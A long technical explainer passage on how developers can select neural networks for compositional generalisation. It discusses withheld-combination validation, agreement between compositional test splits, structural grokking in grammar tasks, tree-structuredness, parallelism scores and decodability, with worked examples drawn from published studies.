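Suppose a developer has to use average validation accuracy to pick one of the 18 standard designs for each dataset. The table shows the average test accuracy (%) of the design each criterion would pick, calculated from the paper's results. Where designs tie for first place, the figure is their average.

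| Dataset | Ordinary validation | Withheld combination | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 58.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 |
| dSprites | 2.2 | 0.1 | 17.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 43.9 | 47.4 | 68.8 |
| MPI3D | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| Shapes3D | 78.0 | 93.8 | 93.8 |

The average gap is 11.7 points for ordinary validation and 8.1 points for the withheld combination, so the order is reversed. Most of the difference comes from Shapes3D, where 17 of the 18 designs tie at 100% on ordinary validation.

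The contrast is larger for the explicitly disentangled design, which had the highest average accuracy on both the withheld and the test combinations of all five datasets. A developer who used the withheld combinations to choose a design would therefore have picked it for every dataset. On ordinary validation, it is clearly first only on Cars3D. On dSprites, it ties with 13 other designs, whose average test accuracy is about 2%, compared with 84% for the disentangled design.

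Withheld combinations probably work better here because each score is an average over many runs. On Shapes3D, each design's score is averaged over ten pairs of attributes and five seeds, so no single combination can decide the result. On dSprites, with one pair and five runs, choosing by accuracy on the withheld combination would have selected a standard design that averaged 0.1% on the test, compared with 17.8% for the best design.

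These averages cannot replace a direct test on tied runs, but a few runs can be reconstructed from the dSprites results. All five ResNet-50 runs scored 100% on ordinary validation but averaged 10.79% on the test, with a standard error of 10.79 points. Five scores can have a standard error equal to their mean only if one run produced the whole average, so one scored about 54% and the other four scored zero. None of the five got even 0.1% of the pictures of the withheld combination right, so a developer would have concluded that all of them had failed.

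The same calculation also shows the opposite mistake. One of the five runs of ConvNeXt-base, a newer type of classifier, got about 11% of the withheld combination right, and the other four got none right. A developer would have kept that run, but all five scored zero on the test.

Withheld combinations could have helped to choose among the explicitly disentangled networks. On both the withheld combination and the test, the networks' averages and standard errors are what one would expect if four of the five runs were nearly perfect and one did very badly. If the same run failed on both, the withheld combination would have identified it, whereas ordinary validation could not, because all five runs scored 100%.

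Changing the network design also improved results by more than perfect checkpoint selection could have. Separate experiments tested *attribute invariant networks*, which have a separate first layer for each attribute and share most of their other layers. On new combinations, these scored an average of 23.43 points higher than an ordinary ResNet-18, with 6.4 to 16% more parameters. These experiments used harder test splits, so the comparison with the nine- or ten-point gap for checkpoint selection is rough.

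### How new the withheld combinations are

When pictures have more than two attributes, the developer also has to decide how much the withheld combinations should differ from the training data. The IBM and ETH Zurich researchers measure this with a *compositional similarity index*, c. They count the attributes each test picture shares with its closest training picture, and c is the lowest count.

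Suppose a network has to name an object's size, shape and colour. With c = 2, the developer might withhold small blue cubes but leave small red cubes and large blue cubes in the training data. A network that treats "small cube" as a single feature can still recognise a small blue cube, because it has seen small cubes in other colours. With c = 1, the developer withholds small cubes of every colour, along with the other pairs, so the network has to separate size from shape.

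The researchers trained more than 5,000 networks in total. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most networks scored around 100% when c was at least 2 but performed poorly when c was 1. A developer who validated only on small blue cubes would therefore again see near-perfect scores from most networks. Korrel and colleagues' lookup networks similarly tied on held-out compositions but differed on held-out tables.

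Withholding pairs of attributes makes validation stricter, but how much stricter depends on the pair. The combination of shape and size was hard for almost every design on all the datasets that include it, while combinations of size and wall colour on Shapes3D were much easier. The researchers suggest that shape and size may be intrinsically hard to separate. A developer who withheld only combinations of size and wall colour could miss this weakness.

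Different tests can still agree about which designs are best. Test accuracy was 11.6 points lower on average when the researchers withheld combinations of all the attributes at once (c = 1) than when they withheld combinations of one pair. The overall pattern was the same, though: simple fully connected networks did worst and the explicitly disentangled design did best. However, the two tests used mostly the same datasets, and both involved naming attributes in pictures.

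### Agreement between compositional tests

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, compared a much wider range of tests. They evaluated six language-processing models on 18 splits of four datasets: COGS, SCAN, and two collections of human-written database questions, GeoQuery and Spider. The models included LSTMs, a Transformer trained from scratch, and pretrained T5 and BART.

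They compared two splits using Kendall's τ, which measures how similar the model rankings on the two splits are. Six models form 15 pairs, and τ is the share of pairs ranked in the same order on both splits minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones.

The average τ between different splits was 0.22, so two splits ranked about 61% of model pairs in the same order on average, compared with 50% by chance. Even repeating the same split with different seeds gave an average τ of only 0.76. Sun and colleagues therefore lowered their threshold for high agreement from 0.8, used in earlier work, to 0.7. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits exceeded that threshold.

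The Transformer scored 56.1% on the COGS generalisation set, and the one-directional LSTM scored 21.3%. On SCAN's length split, the LSTM scored 15.3% and the Transformer scored zero. A developer who chose between these two models by validating on one dataset would have picked the worse model for the other.

Sun and colleagues found that agreement between splits depended more on whether they came from the same dataset than on whether they tested the same kind of generalisation, such as length. Splits of the human-written datasets also agreed with each other much better (0.54 on average) than splits of the synthetic ones did (0.22). These findings support withholding combinations from the developer's own data rather than relying on a public benchmark that supposedly tests the same ability.

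To the researchers' surprise, many of the strongest agreements were between an ordinary random split and a compositional one. This may be because the models still made enough errors on familiar questions for ordinary accuracy to separate them. On GeoQuery's random split, for example, the two LSTMs, the Transformer and T5 scored 74.0%, 78.9%, 82.3% and 92.5%. They came in the same order on the split that withholds sentence templates, with 46.5%, 55.9%, 56.7% and 91.0%. On COGS, in contrast, the same four models all scored between 99.1% and 99.7% on the ordinary test.

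A model that is better overall may score higher on familiar examples and on two different sets of new ones. Scores on the two new sets would then be correlated, but a developer could have chosen the same model with ordinary validation. Withholding combinations is worthwhile only if scores on one new set predict scores on another among models that do equally well on familiar data.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly. They fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, with between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters, to judge how two sentences are logically related, for example whether the first implies the second. Each model learned from at most 128 examples from one dataset, either MNLI or SNLI. They then measured accuracy at many checkpoints, both on the dataset used for training and on seven others.

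They removed the influence of in-domain accuracy in three steps:

1. For each unfamiliar test set, they fitted a curve that predicts a checkpoint's accuracy on it from its in-domain accuracy.
2. They subtracted the prediction from the actual accuracy. If a checkpoint should score 70% on a test set and actually scores 74%, its residual is +4 points.
3. They calculated the correlation between the residuals on two test sets, known as a *partial correlation*.

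A high partial correlation means that checkpoints that do better than expected on one unfamiliar test set also tend to do so on the other, which is the property a withheld validation set needs.

Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern in the correlations between test sets. Some pairs had strong positive partial correlations, but the same pair could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another. The correlations didn't become consistently stronger in larger models, and they depended little on the training dataset. A developer who picked a checkpoint by its accuracy on one unfamiliar test set could therefore have got a worse result on another.

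The finished models show similar conflicts. After training on MNLI, the largest OPT model averaged 89.0% in-domain and the largest OLMo2 model averaged 87.4%. On SciTail, which uses science questions, OPT scored 74.7% and OLMo2 53.7%. On PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs, OPT scored 48.6%, slightly below chance, and OLMo2 scored 66.9%. The two models are within 2 points of each other in-domain, but OPT is about 20 points better on SciTail and about 20 points worse on PAWS.

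The seven test sets differ from the training data in many ways, and most of them don't isolate new combinations of familiar parts. Withheld combinations from one dataset could be more consistent with each other, as the random and compositional splits of GeoQuery were. The language models may also have seen some of the test sets during pretraining. Boglioni and colleagues checked for signs of this, but most of the results were inconclusive.

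A developer can reduce the risk by holding out several kinds of combination from the training data and recording a separate score for each. If no network scores highest on all of them, the developer has to decide which kind of new combination is most likely to matter in use.

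## Late generalisation in grammar tasks and a measure of tree structure

Loss and accuracy depend on a network's outputs, but a developer can also examine how the network represents its inputs, which requires no examples of new combinations. One measure of these representations, tree-structuredness, estimates how closely a network follows the phrase structure of a sentence. Researchers have used it to study small language models trained on English grammar. These models all reach near-perfect validation accuracy, but many handle new sentence structures only much later, if at all.

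### Two rules for forming a question

In the question-formation task, a network has to turn a statement into a question by moving one auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. For example, "My walrus does move" becomes "Does my walrus move?"

When there are two auxiliaries, the network has to select one to move. The *linear rule* uses word order and moves the first auxiliary. The *hierarchical rule* uses sentence structure and moves the auxiliary of the main verb, as English requires. The rules give the same result for the first statement below and different results for the second.

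| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

The training set has 100,000 examples. Half ask the network to turn a statement into a question, using only statements in which the first auxiliary is also the main one, so both rules fit all of them. The other half ask it to copy a statement unchanged. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that the copying half also includes statements like the second one in the table, so that networks become familiar with their structure. The network therefore sees clauses attached to the subject only when copying, never when forming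 a question.

The generalisation set consists of 10,000 examples of this missing combination. A network that follows the linear rule scores 100% on the validation set and 0% on the generalisation set, while one that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on both. Guessing among the four auxiliaries (do, does, don't, doesn't) would score about 25%.

In a second task, tense inflection, the model must put a sentence such as "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. Under the hierarchical rule, the verb agrees with its subject, "zebra", and becomes "swims". Under the linear rule, it agrees with the nearest noun, "yaks", and becomes "swim". Both rules give the same verb form in every training example.

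### Improvement after validation has levelled off

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformer language models on both tasks. They also trained models on a third task, predicting closing brackets in nested strings, and tested them on nesting patterns absent from training. They tried depths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, with ten seeds per depth. Each run lasted 300,000 steps on the grammar tasks and 400,000 on the bracket task.

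Earlier studies had reported generalisation accuracies below 20% on the grammar tasks, but they had used early stopping based on in-distribution validation, as in the original COGS experiments. When Murty and colleagues applied the same stopping rule to their own runs at the best depth, mean generalisation accuracy was under 40% on question formation and under 50% on tense inflection. By the end of training, it had risen to just under 90% and just under 80% respectively, and several seeds had nearly perfect accuracy. They call this late improvement *structural grokking*, after "grokking", a similar effect on small algorithmic tasks in which networks begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data.

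Generalisation also depended on model depth. Murty and colleagues counted the seeds whose generalisation accuracy passed 80% at some point in training. Most did at intermediate depths, but few or none did at the shallowest and deepest. The earlier studies had used either one to three layers or twelve, which may also have contributed to their poor results.

Ten seeds give only a rough success rate. If eight of ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 44 to 97%. Smaller samples can mislead badly. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with about 12,000 parameters on other tasks, describes three apparent findings from single seeds that disappeared in repeat experiments with many seeds. One was that training on a graphics processor suppresses grokking.

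The training objective is another reason for the earlier failures. Ahuja and colleagues point out that earlier researchers trained networks to predict only the output sentence, whereas Murty and colleagues trained theirs to predict every word of the input and output. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives, with five seeds and 300,000 steps for each. On question formation, models that predicted every word averaged about 75% on the generalisation set, and some seeds reached 100%. Models that predicted only the output sentence did much worse despite the long training, and none of their seeds reached 100%. Validation accuracy on this task was close to 100% with every objective.

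The rise from below 20% to around 80% between studies therefore reflects changes in training length, depth and objective. Comparing early and late checkpoints within Murty and colleagues' runs gives better evidence for the effect of longer training, because nothing else changed.

These question-formation results count only the first word of each question. A network that produced "Does my walrus who sing does move?" would count as correct, although it removed the wrong auxiliary from the statement. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) report that networks in earlier work typically got 0% of the complete questions right. Their own standard transformers favoured the hierarchical rule for the first word but the linear rule for the whole question. Those transformers had only about 200,000 parameters, compared with 18 million in Ahuja and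 colleagues' question-formation models, so larger networks might do better after long training. But a developer who selects networks by first-word accuracy could still choose one that writes ungrammatical questions.

### Both rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues found that a single network can contain both rules. They searched for subsets of a network's attention heads (the components that pass information between words) after 15,000 training steps, when its generalisation accuracy was 30%. They left the network's weights unchanged and trained only a switch that kept or removed each head.

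Using 100 examples from the generalisation set, they found a subset of heads that scored 100% on new sentence structures. They then searched for a subset that was right on the training data but wrong on the 100 examples, and found one that scored 100% on familiar structures and 0% on new ones, as the linear rule would. They could still find both subsets through most of training, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule. The same procedure found neither subset in networks with random weights.

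Runs with equal validation scores may therefore differ in how strongly each rule influences their answers, rather than in which rule they have learned. If so, checking whether the hierarchical rule is present wouldn't be enough to rank the runs. A developer with 100 labelled examples might get better results by using them to decide which heads to remove from a mediocre network than by using them to choose between networks, although the examples would then be part of training.

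### Comparing a phrase with and without its context

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced tree-structuredness in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*. In a tree-structured computation, a network would first represent "red apples", in the same way in every sentence, and then combine the result with the rest of the sentence. A transformer can mix information from any word into any other, so its representation of the phrase may depend heavily on the surrounding words.

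To measure this dependence, the researchers process the sentence normally and combine the final vectors for the words in the phrase into a single vector, $v$. They then process it again with a mask that prevents those words from drawing on anything outside the phrase, which gives a second vector, $\tilde v$. The cosine distance between the two is

$$d = 1 - \frac{v \cdot \tilde v}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert \tilde v\rVert}.$$

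It is zero if the vectors point in the same direction, and it grows as the context changes the direction of the phrase's representation.

The researchers repeat this for every sequence of neighbouring words in the sentence. They then look for the binary tree that best fits the network. A binary tree divides the sentence into two parts, divides each part into two, and so on down to single words. The best-fitting tree is the one with the lowest sum of distances for all the phrases it contains.

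The tree score compares this cost with the average over all possible trees:

$$t = \text{average over sentences of}\;\bigl[\text{mean cost of all trees} - \text{lowest cost}\bigr].$$

Subtracting from the mean is necessary because a network could ignore context completely. All its distances would then be zero, so every tree would fit perfectly, and without the subtraction the network would look ideally tree-like.

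### A four-word sentence

Here are invented distances for the phrases in "small dogs chase cats".

| Phrase | Distance |
|---|---|
| small dogs | 0.1 |
| dogs chase | 0.5 |
| chase cats | 0.2 |
| small dogs chase | 0.4 |
| dogs chase cats | 0.4 |

Single words appear in every tree, so they add the same amount to each tree's total distance and don't affect the score. The whole sentence has no outside context, so its distance is zero. A four-word sentence has five possible binary trees.

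| Tree | Cost |
|---|---|
| ((small dogs) (chase cats)) | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| (((small dogs) chase) cats) | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |
| (small (dogs (chase cats))) | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 |
| ((small (dogs chase)) cats) | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| (small ((dogs chase) cats)) | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |

The first tree fits best, with a total distance of 0.3, and is also the grammatically correct one. The mean total distance across the trees is 0.64, so the score for this sentence is 0.64 − 0.3 = 0.34. If every phrase had a distance of 0.4, every tree would have a total distance of 0.8 and the score would be zero, because no grouping of the words would fit better than any other.

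Because the score depends on the contrast between trees, it can rise even when every phrase depends more on its context. If all the distances in the first table doubled, for example, the score would double to 0.68. This could matter when a developer compares networks with very different overall levels of context dependence.

Longer sentences have far more possible trees, and a sentence of ten words has 4,862. Murty and colleagues therefore use a faster, approximate search. It splits the sentence where the two parts have the lowest total distance, then splits each part the same way. They estimate the average by comparing each chosen split with a random one.

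Murty and colleagues also prove that the best tree-structured network's error in imitating the transformer is at most the total cost of the lowest-cost trees. A tree-structured network could, in principle, output exactly the context-free vector for each phrase, and its error would then equal that total.

To test whether the trees reflect how their transformers process sentences, they added noise to individual words. In six of eight models, a word's representation changed more when the noise affected another word in the same phrase than when it affected an equally distant word outside the phrase. Randomly chosen trees showed no such pattern.

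However, the best-fitting trees needn't match standard grammar. On COGS, their agreement with the correct trees was 75.6%, against 75.2% for a baseline that always splits off the first word. On a modified version of PCFG and on GeoQuery, the baseline did better, by 12 and 22 points respectively. The researchers also used some grammatical annotation when they applied the method in 2022. They let words draw on outside context in the early layers and used the correct trees to choose the layer at which the mask began.

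### Choosing a depth and choosing a run

Murty and colleagues (2023) compared the tree score with two other internal measures. *Weight norm* is the overall size of a network's weights, which they divided by the number of layers. *Attention sparsity* measures how strongly the network concentrates on a few words at a time, and is the negative of the average entropy of its attention. An attention head that attends equally to four words has an entropy of about 1.39 and a sparsity of −1.39, while one that attends to a single word has zero entropy and a sparsity of zero, the highest possible.

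They calculated all three measures every 3,000 steps, using 10,000 training examples for the tree score and attention sparsity. For each grammar task, they plotted the shallowest depth, the deepest with at least one successful run, and the one that generalised best. The tree score was highest at the best depth on both tasks. Weight norm and attention sparsity increased during training at every depth and did not identify the best one.

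The paper gives conflicting accounts of how weight norm and attention sparsity vary with depth. In the introduction, both rise steadily as models get deeper, but in the results section, both are highest in shallow models. In either account, the highest values occur at depths that generalise poorly, so a developer could not find a good depth by picking the highest value of either measure.

This experiment shows that the tree score can help to choose among depths, but not that it can choose among seeds at one depth, because the paper doesn't compare the scores of successful and unsuccessful runs of the same model. Since the best seeds were nearly perfect, choosing a run at random would leave a selection gap of a little over 10 points on question formation and about 20 points on tense inflection, even at the right depth.

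The 2022 paper by Murty and colleagues comes closer to testing how to choose among runs. They trained a model with a four-layer encoder on COGS and GeoQuery, with five seeds for each, and saved checkpoints throughout training. Across these checkpoints, the tree score had a higher rank correlation with compositional accuracy than in-domain accuracy did. They therefore recommend choosing the checkpoint with the highest tree score when in-domain accuracies are similar. They left out the modified PCFG dataset because in-domain accuracy predicted generalisation perfectly there.

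These correlations combine differences between seeds with changes over time. Tree scores and compositional accuracy both tend to rise during training, so they can be highly correlated even if the score can't identify the best finished run. Here is an invented example.

| Checkpoint | Tree score | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, early | 1 | 5% |
| Run A, middle | 3 | 12% |
| Run A, final | 6 | 60% |
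| Run B, early | 2 | 10% |
| Run B, middle | 4 | 40% |
| Run B, final | 5 | 90% |

Although the rank correlation across all six checkpoints is 0.94, a developer who picked the final network with the higher tree score would choose run A and get 30 points less accuracy. The number of training steps might also predict compositional accuracy better than in-domain accuracy does, simply because it keeps increasing after in-domain accuracy levels off. To test whether the score is useful for choosing among runs, researchers would need to compare finished networks that differ only in their seed.

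A related criterion, agreement with the correct trees, did worse in the 2023 experiments than in the 2022 ones. In 2022, it also predicted compositional accuracy on COGS and GeoQuery better than in-domain accuracy did. In 2023, all the models trained on the grammar tasks developed trees close to the correct ones, whether or not they generalised.

### What makes seeds agree or diverge

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) show that the training data largely determine which rule a network learns and how much results vary between random seeds. They trained networks with 50 random seeds on each of several versions of the grammar datasets. In the main question-formation experiments, they kept the ambiguous question examples and changed only the statements the network had to copy.

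Statements with *centre-embedded* clauses were crucial for learning the hierarchical rule. These clauses come between the subject and its verb, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". Without them in the training data, none of the 50 random seeds produced a network that learned the rule. When all the copied statements had centre-embedded clauses, most seeds did. In-distribution accuracy was 100% in every case. Qin and colleagues explain that a network can usually predict a verb from the nearest noun, but a centre-embedded clause forces it to track which noun is the subject.

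Small changes in the mixture had large effects. When 1% of the copied statements had their clauses at the end instead of in the middle, networks became much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. At 99%, networks consistently learned the linear rule and scored 0% on the generalisation set. Removing the last 1% of centre-embedded statements raised accuracy to about 25%, which is chance level, because the networks no longer followed either rule.

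On the original dataset, the seeds diverged late. When training loss levelled off, every run scored 0% on the generalisation set. Accuracy then began to rise, but it swung widely in many runs and ended at very different levels. Choosing among the runs at the earlier point would have been useless, because they all followed the linear rule. (Murty and colleagues' higher average under early stopping suggests that their stopping point came somewhat later.)

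Qin and colleagues measured these swings by *total variation*, the average change in generalisation accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. A run that scores 90%, 20%, 80% and 30% at successive checkpoints changes by 70, 60 and 50 points, an average of 60. Across different mixtures of copied statements, stable runs ended at either 100% or 0%, while runs with large swings tended to end in between.

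A stable run can therefore be completely wrong, so total variation alone can't identify a good one. Calculating it also requires labelled examples of new combinations. But if a developer knows that the candidates have all settled on one rule or the other, one such example is enough to tell the good runs from the bad. Unstable runs are harder to judge because their accuracy can change greatly within a few thousand steps, so the developer has to choose a checkpoint as well as a run.

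Runs with different random seeds also gave different results when the copied statements had too little structural variety. Qin and colleagues kept the number of statements at 50,000, all with centre-embedded clauses, and varied the number of distinct syntax trees. With fewer than five trees, training was stable, but networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With about 5 to 20 trees, training became unstable. With at least 50, networks reliably learned the general hierarchical rule. When 99% of the statements favoured the linear rule, the same three stages appeared, but the networks with the most varied data learned the linear rule instead.

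Ahuja and colleagues found a similar effect of variety in a simpler subject-verb agreement task. Networks trained on 120 types of sentence learned the hierarchical rule, while networks trained on 12 types had no clear preference. One possible reason is that a hierarchical grammar describes varied data more compactly. The researchers' hierarchical grammar for the larger set needed 38 rules, compared with 63 for one based on word order.

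### Changing the training to reduce the need for selection

These results suggest that a developer can sometimes change the training data instead of searching through many seeds. If most runs learn the right rule, a randomly chosen run is usually good enough. But the developer has to know which rule is right and which sentences favour it, because networks that learn the wrong rule still score 100% on validation.

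The most direct change is to add examples that only the right rule can explain. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 of these to the 100,000 original examples. The networks then generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, and the researchers could no longer find heads that implemented the linear rule. This works well if the developer can obtain such examples, but the test combination is then no longer new. Qin and colleagues' approach is more useful when the examples are unavailable, because it changes only the copied statements and leaves the questions ambiguous.

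Another option is to train for tree structure directly. Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025) did this in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*. They used a parser to find the phrases in each training sentence, then added a loss term that encourages the network to represent each phrase independently of the words around it. They applied the term to two of the eight attention heads in one layer, once every 20 steps. The table shows generalisation accuracy (%) over four seeds.

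| Task and training | Mean ± standard deviation | Best seed |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation, standard | 42.1 ± 15.4 | 66.9 |
| Question formation, with tree term | 99.6 ± 0.7 | 100.0 |
| Tense inflection, standard | 47.2 ± 16.7 | 71.1 |
| Tense inflection, with tree term | 90.4 ± 6.3 | 98.3 |

With standard training, choosing a seed at random leaves an expected selection gap of about 24 or 25 points. The tree term reduces this to 0.4 points on question formation and 8 points on tense inflection, and even the worst choice would probably beat the best standard run. The researchers changed the structure and accuracy rose, which is stronger evidence that tree structure helps networks generalise than a correlation would be. This result still doesn't show that differences in the tree score between ordinary runs are large or reliable enough for selection. The parser also gives the network information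 about sentence structure that ordinary training doesn't provide.

The standard runs in this experiment did much worse than those in Murty and colleagues' 2023 study, despite lasting 500,000 steps. All of them had four layers, which may not suit question formation. But Ahuja and colleagues also used four layers on tense inflection and averaged about 75%, so other training settings probably matter too. Nandi and colleagues' standard runs took an average of 460,000 steps to level off on question formation and 427,000 on tense inflection. A developer who copied the earlier limit of 300,000 steps would have stopped most of these runs too soon.

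DuSell and Cotterell instead changed the network's design, which required neither a parser nor training long past convergence. They replaced one attention layer with a *stack*, a memory in which the last item stored is the first retrieved. A stack suits nested phrases because the network can set aside an unfinished phrase, process the clause that interrupts it and then return. Their most successful version can track many possible sentence structures at once. It produced the complete question correctly 32% of the time on average over five runs, and favoured the hierarchical rule over the linear one. On a version of tense inflection, it did better than the other designs but still favoured the linear rule.

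## Representation measures: parallel directions and readable parts

Tree-structuredness applies to sentences, because it measures how a network groups neighbouring words. Many tasks combine parts that have no order, such as an object's colour and shape. For these tasks, researchers have measured other properties of a network's hidden activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute from an input. Two of these properties correlated with success on new combinations, but mostly in comparisons between networks that differed in training data or size, rather than only in their random seed.

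### Colour and shape as directions

Suppose two networks represent each object as a point in a plane, and their training data contains no green cubes. Here are the points for four objects in each network.

| Object | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red cube | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Green cylinder | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Green cube (withheld) | (2, 1) | (0, 3) |

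In network A, changing a cylinder into a cube shifts the point by (2, 0) for both colours. In network B, the shift is (2, 0) for red objects and (0, 2) for green ones. The *parallelism score*, or p-score, is the cosine of the angle between the two shifts. If h is the network's vector for an object, then

$$V_{\text{red}} = h(\text{red cube}) - h(\text{red cylinder}), \qquad V_{\text{green}} = h(\text{green cube}) - h(\text{green cylinder}),$$

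$$p = \frac{V_{\text{red}} \cdot V_{\text{green}}}{\lVert V_{\text{red}}\rVert\,\lVert V_{\text{green}}\rVert}.$$

The score is 1 if the shifts point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Network A scores 1 and network B scores 0.

Parallel shifts can help because what a network learns about red objects then also applies to green ones. Suppose each network's output layer labels an object "cube" when the first coordinate is above 1. Both networks label the three familiar objects correctly. Network A also labels the green cube correctly, while network B labels it a cylinder.

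The two networks differ only in where they place the green cube, so a developer with no pictures of green cubes can't calculate the score for either. With more colours and shapes, training can include all four combinations in some sets. In the grid from the first section, for example, one such set is red triangles, green triangles, red stars and green stars. A developer could calculate the score from these sets, which make up 6 of the grid's 36, but would have to assume that shifts that are parallel for familiar combinations are also parallel for new ones.

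### Parallelism in networks trained on different data

In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, Del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025) measured the p-score of transformers trained on pictures of three to ten simple objects (cubes, cylinders and spheres). Each picture came with a text description that had some attributes missing, which the transformers had to fill in. Spheres occurred in every colour, but the researchers withheld some colours of cubes and cylinders from training. They tested whether the transformers could name the shape of cubes and cylinders in the withheld colours.

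They changed the training data in three ways. The most effective was using more colours while keeping the number of examples at 75,000. The table shows accuracy (%) at naming shapes, averaged over three seeds.

| Colours in training | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6 | 0.6 |
| 27 | 96.9 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 96.9 | 48.5 |
| 125 | 96.1 | 81.8 |
| 216 | 96.3 | 90.0 |

With 8 colours, accuracy on new combinations was far below the 33% expected from guessing, so the networks had apparently learned to infer shape from colour. If blue cubes occur in training but blue cylinders never do, such a network will call a blue cylinder a cube. More data of the same kind lowered accuracy on new combinations slightly, from 2.1% with an eighth of the 8-colour examples to 0.6% with all of them. With 216 colours, accuracy reached 81.0% with only a quarter of the examples.

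Accuracy on familiar combinations was highest with 8 colours, so a developer who used it to choose between these training sets would have picked the worst one.

The second change limited each picture to three colours, and the third randomly shifted the hues in each picture. With 64 colours, either change could raise accuracy on new combinations from 48.5% to more than 63%, but with 8 colours, neither raised it above 1%.

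Del Río and colleagues calculated the p-score by comparing 3,500 sets of four objects from 1,024 pictures. Across the networks from all these experiments, the p-score correlated with accuracy on new combinations at 0.73. The correlation was similar within each type of experiment, at 0.76 for the number of colours, 0.69 for the limit per picture and 0.73 for the hue shifts. They don't specify whether the 1,024 pictures included withheld combinations. Either way, a developer would need to know the colour and shape of every object to find matching sets.

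A correlation of 0.73 means that the p-score accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy. But the networks also differed in their training data, and a measure of the data alone predicted accuracy slightly better. This measure, *normalised mutual information*, is how much an object's colour reveals about its shape. With two equally common colours and shapes, it is 1 if all red objects are cubes and all green ones are cylinders, and 0 if each colour is split evenly between the shapes. Its correlation with accuracy on new combinations was −0.79, although the two correlations may not cover exactly the same networks.

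This measure has the same value for every network trained on a given dataset, so it can't distinguish between seeds. A correlation of 0.73 across datasets is therefore no evidence that the p-score can distinguish between them.

The seeds in these experiments also differed too little for a good test. With 216 colours, the standard error of 0.4 points over three seeds implies a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so choosing a seed at random would leave an expected selection gap of about 0.6 points. Even in the most variable condition, the expected gap would be only about 4 points.

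Another measure from the same paper could have misled a developer. It scores *disentanglement*, the degree to which each number in a network's vector carries information about only one attribute. As the number of colours rose, the vectors that the network used to name shapes became more disentangled, but those it used to name colours became less so. Yet accuracy at naming colours on new combinations rose from 50.5% with 8 colours to 77.9% with 216.

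### Reading the parts of a task

Another approach is to test whether a simple decoder can read the parts of a task from a network's activations. *Scale leads to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) does this with multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next.

Their main tasks combine modules, which are randomly generated weight matrices $\Theta_1, \dots, \Theta_M$. Each task uses at most K of the M modules and gives each one a strength $z_k$ between 0.5 and 1. For an input x, the correct output is

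$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k z_k \Theta_k x\Bigr),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and Ω is a fixed matrix shared by all tasks. The network receives x and a description of the task, and has to produce the output. Here the modules are the atoms and the tasks are the compounds, and the test consists of tasks withheld from training.

The decoder has to recover z, the list of strengths, which has a zero for every unused module. It predicts z as a weighted sum of the activations h in one layer. Redhardt and colleagues fit its weights W on the training tasks by minimising

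$$\sum_i \lVert z_i - W h_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where the second term keeps the weights small. They then score it on the withheld tasks by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (z - \hat z)^2}{\sum (z - \bar z)^2},$$

where $\hat z$ is the prediction and $\bar z$ the average. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

For example, suppose one module has strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 1 in four tasks. Always guessing the mean, 0.5, gives a total squared error of 1. A decoder that predicts 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 has a total squared error of 0.04, so its R² is 0.96. A decoder that predicts 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 has a total of 0.64, so its R² is 0.36.

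Networks with more readable parts did better on withheld tasks. In one set of experiments, the researchers varied the share of tasks withheld from training between 12.5% and 99%. A linear fit on decodability explained 94 to 100% of the variation in success, depending on how many modules each task could combine. When they varied network size instead, the fit explained 84 to 93%. They found similarly strong links in a simulated grid world, where the network had to choose actions to suit new combinations of preferences.

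These links are much stronger than the p-score's, but they don't show that decodability can rank seeds. Each point averages three seeds, which hides the differences between seeds that a developer would want to predict. The points also differ in training data or network size, both of which affect generalisation.

The measure was less reliable among successful networks, where choosing the type with higher decodability would have meant choosing the one that scored slightly lower on withheld tasks. Networks that received each task as a set of solved examples had a decodability of 0.90 and scored 0.97 on withheld tasks. Those that received the strengths in a scrambled form had a decodability of 0.94 and scored 0.95.

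Calculating the decoder's score also requires withheld tasks and a list of their parts. In these experiments, anyone who has both can work out the correct outputs and measure accuracy directly. Decodability is more useful when new inputs are easy to write but outputs are hard to check.

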